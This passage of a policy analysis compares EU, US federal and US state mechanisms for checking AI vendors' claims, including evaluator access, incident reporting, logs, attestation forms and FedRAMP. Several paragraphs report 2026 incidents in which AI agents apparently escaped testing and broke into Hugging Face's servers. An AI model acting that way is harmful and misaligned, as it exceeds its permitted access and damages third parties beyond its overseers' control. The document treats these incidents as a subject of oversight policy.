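Article 92 doesn't define "technical means", but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access may include the weights, the machines that host the model, and tools to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may extend to everything the vendor's own employees can use, so on paper the Commission can demand the employee-level access that OpenAI promised evaluators in September and didn't fully grant in November. Access has to suit the evaluation's purpose, so a copyright dispute probably wouldn't justify requesting the weights.

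The Commission may also set a minimum speed for the access, so a vendor can't comply with a connection too slow for a proper test. Where necessary to protect the evaluation, it may tell the vendor to switch off logging that would show what the Commission's testers did. That would stop the vendor from learning what the testers were investigating. It would also make a leak harder to trace, so the Commission would need to keep its own record.

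With access to the hosting machines, the Commission could answer the hospital's question as CAISI could, by announcing whether the tested weights match those in service. The regulation does not require it to do so.

Under the regulation, if a vendor shares information in real time or close to it, through an API or something similar, the Commission decides how the feed works and how long it lasts. Such a feed could list the model versions in service, with a hash and the filter settings for each. This provision is the closest any of these laws comes to an attestation interface, but it covers only how information reaches the Commission. The Commission would still need grounds under the Act to ask for the list, and the hospital wouldn't see it.

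Vendors must also sign the documents they submit, using a type of electronic signature that EU law treats as equal to a handwritten one. The EU therefore already requires attestations in the broad sense, but the Commission still has to check whether their content is true.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to help. When assessing their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with vendors over at least the previous 12 months. This rule affects METR and Apollo Research, which have agreements with the vendors they know best, but it doesn't automatically exclude them. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence. etailment reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments.

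### The first information requests

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first asked vendors, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the Commission wanted to know what access outside evaluators get and how vendors follow up on the evaluators' recommendations.

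DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies had replied by 9 November. Three days earlier, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, such as how many had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

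A duty to report can't reveal an incident that nobody noticed. The threat of a fine may stop a vendor from hiding an incident it knows about, but to find an unnoticed one, the Commission would have to search the vendor's logs, perhaps by using its access powers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter whose signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on vendors' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

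Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

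The official's reading seems reasonable for the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent that breaks into a real company's servers is no longer only taking a test. But that reading would not cover a model that a vendor uses internally and that never escapes. Outsiders know least about this kind of use, and a vendor could object to a request for its logs by arguing that such use isn't covered.

### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

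The Commission's powers help outside evaluators only if it appoints them. Other evaluators must rely on the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that vendors can use to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few vendors whose models pose systemic risks, according to the European Commission.

In the English text on the Future of Life Institute's website, signatories promise external evaluators "adequate" access to a model before release. This includes activations, raw output scores, reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". The wording is loose enough for Charnock and colleagues to have read anything from black-box to white-box access into it. Some of the other commitments are more definite:

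- Vendors won't store or analyse the prompts and answers from external tests before release unless the evaluator agrees.
- After release, an adequate number of evaluators get free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Vendors won't retaliate against those evaluators if they follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.
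- If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the vendor reports this within five days of finding out.

Under the last of these, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due by 25 July, since the company connected its agents with the attack on 20 July. The Code covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, so its signatories can't easily argue that an incident during a test doesn't count. However, the Code can't extend the Act, and the Commission can fine a vendor only for something the Act covers.

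Vendors may skip the external evaluation if the model is no riskier than another that has already been through the process, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, found no qualified evaluator. While evaluators are scarce, vendors could use the second exception often.

The Code also requires vendors to send the AI Office a report before each release. The report must include the system prompt and describe the versions in use and how their safeguards differ. The regulator therefore receives much of the configuration information that the hospital lacks. The public gets at most a summary, from which the vendor can remove commercially sensitive details.

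One of the Code's security measures might eventually help the hospital more. The Code lists confidential computing with "attested trusted execution environments", again "as appropriate", to protect unpublished weights from theft. The same system could also supply the hardware evidence that the hospital needs.

### Logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. A tool that counts as a medical device may also be high-risk, but one that only tidies up doctors' notes may not be. The hospital would therefore first have to establish whether its summariser is high-risk.

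If an AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act, the company that sells the complete product must build it to record events automatically (Article 12). That company and the organization using the product, such as a hospital, must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26), and the authorities can request them. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

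The logs should help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't require a hash of the model or a record of the vendor's filter decisions, so a hospital could comply fully and still have no evidence of which model weights produced a faulty summary.

The model's vendor has these duties only if it also sells the complete product. But Article 25 requires the seller of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and "technical access" that the seller needs to comply. A seller could cite this requirement when asking the vendor for fixed version names, change notices and receipts. The vendor could reply that the seller can comply without them, and the Act doesn't resolve that disagreement.

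### Voluntary access in the United States

American federal policy offers no equivalent of Article 92. The text of the June 2026 order, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), directs agencies to set up a voluntary process with three parts:

1. The government measures a model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
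2. The vendor may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The government and the vendor choose trusted partners who get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attacks.

The order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of early access, and describes the final version as giving it 30 days before public release. However, the order's text counts the 30 days back from the release to partners. If partners received a model on 1 March and the public on 1 April, the government's access could start on 30 January, about two months before the public's.

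The White House said in August that it had finished the testing framework on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Because the benchmark is classified, vendors may need to ask the government whether their models are covered (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order*), and outsiders can't check the government's decision.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the threshold and apply it. The article proposes that government-funded research centres act as independent assessors, because they don't depend on vendors' money. This would make the government's decision more credible, but the hospital would still learn nothing about invented diagnoses, because the benchmark covers only hacking.

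The order requires no logs, audits or public statements, but it may still put pressure on vendors. TechTarget notes that nobody knows how voluntary the process will be for companies that hold or want federal contracts.

In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, AP reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. CAISI's agreements with five vendors are also voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, binds nobody unless it becomes law.

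### Statements and audits under state law

States have gone further than the federal government, though mostly by requiring vendors to describe their own work. The entries for SB 813 and AB 1405 cover the versions legislators considered in 2025.

| Measure | Type of duty | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Statements | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical incidents |
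| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Statements | Large developers publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits | The audits start in 2028 |
| California's SB 813 (bill) | Optional certification | Approved private bodies would certify developers, who would gain a defence in some lawsuits |
| California's AB 1405 (bill) | Rules for auditors | AI auditors would have to enrol with the state |

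SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and to regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. It prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. Because SB 53 gives outside evaluators no right of access, an employee who knows that a published statement is false may be the only person able to expose it.

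The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. For a vendor with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A filter that leaks patients' details would normally fall outside that definition.

Illinois' approach could produce better evidence than California's or New York's because an audit can test a vendor's statements. How much better depends on the auditor's access. An auditor who reads only the vendor's policies can confirm that a policy on filters exists, but one who can search the logs and compare hashes can find out whether the filters were running. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would be useful for stating which level of access an audit law expects.

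AB 1405 covers auditors' conduct, which matters once a law requires companies to hire them. SB 813 would make outside checks voluntary and reward vendors that accept them. But a vendor could look for the certifier with the easiest rules, so the state would have to supervise certifiers closely.

### The rise and fall of a signed form

The US government can also write conditions into its contracts. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies that buy language models to request, among other things, a usage policy, documents describing the model or system, and a way for users to report problems. The executive order behind this guidance tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Requesting a hash of the weights would be consistent with that limit, but the guidance doesn't include one.

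An older federal requirement came closer to attestation. After hackers broke into government networks through a SolarWinds software update in 2020, the government decided that its suppliers should follow secure development practices. In March 2024 it published the Secure Software Development Attestation Form. A supplier's chief executive or an authorised employee signed it to confirm, for example, that the supplier separated its development systems and checked its code for vulnerabilities. A supplier could submit an approved outside assessor's report instead.

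The form applied to ordinary software, but it had the same weakness as a vendor's signed statement about a model. It described the company's practices but didn't identify the exact program an agency was running. An agency could collect a form from every supplier and still not know whether last week's update had followed those practices.

In January 2025, President Biden ordered changes that would have dealt with part of this. Suppliers would have had to submit machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence, and the government's cybersecurity agency would have checked a sample. President Trump cancelled these plans in June 2025. In January 2026, the budget office withdrew the general requirement for the form, arguing that the requirement had put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies can still choose to use the form.

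Signed forms may still be useful despite this history, because a false statement to the government can lead to prosecution or a large payment. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented the security of products it sold to federal agencies. The settlement contained no finding of liability. Such cases can punish a vendor and deter others, but they usually come years after the sale.

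The government cancelled the plan before anyone could find out whether the supporting evidence would have worked. A new administration can drop a requirement that rests on executive orders and budget-office memos, whereas a clause in the hospital's own contract would last as long as the contract.

### FedRAMP and evidence from live systems

FedRAMP approves cloud services for federal use. Traditionally, a cloud firm wrote hundreds of pages about its security, an independent assessor checked them, and a federal agency decided whether to accept the risk. Other agencies could then reuse the assessment. Similarly, the hospital's evaluator could assess a model carefully once, and many hospitals could use the result.

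In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a new route called 20x, which relies on automated checks and machine-readable evidence, such as files in NIST's OSCAL format. Suppose every administrator must use two-factor login. Under the old method, the firm describes its policy and the assessor examines some accounts. Under the new one, a program queries the login system and produces a dated list of accounts that break the rule. The assessor reviews both the program and its results.

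Frequent checks find failures sooner. If a filter stops working at a random moment, a yearly review will detect the failure after six months on average, and a daily automatic check after 12 hours. If a vendor changes its filters every week, an annual form will also describe only one of the year's 52 configurations.

The list could still be false, like any OSCAL file, because the cloud firm runs the program that produces it. A daily file on the state of the hospital model's privacy filter would be much better evidence if it came from an enclave running independently reviewed software.

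A buyer would do best to ask for both a signed form and evidence it can check. The form should name the executive responsible and cover matters that no program can measure, such as whether the vendor has disclosed every serious incident it knows about. For the model version and the state of the filters, the contract should require evidence that the hospital can check before it sends a record, and should let the hospital withhold payment if the check fails.
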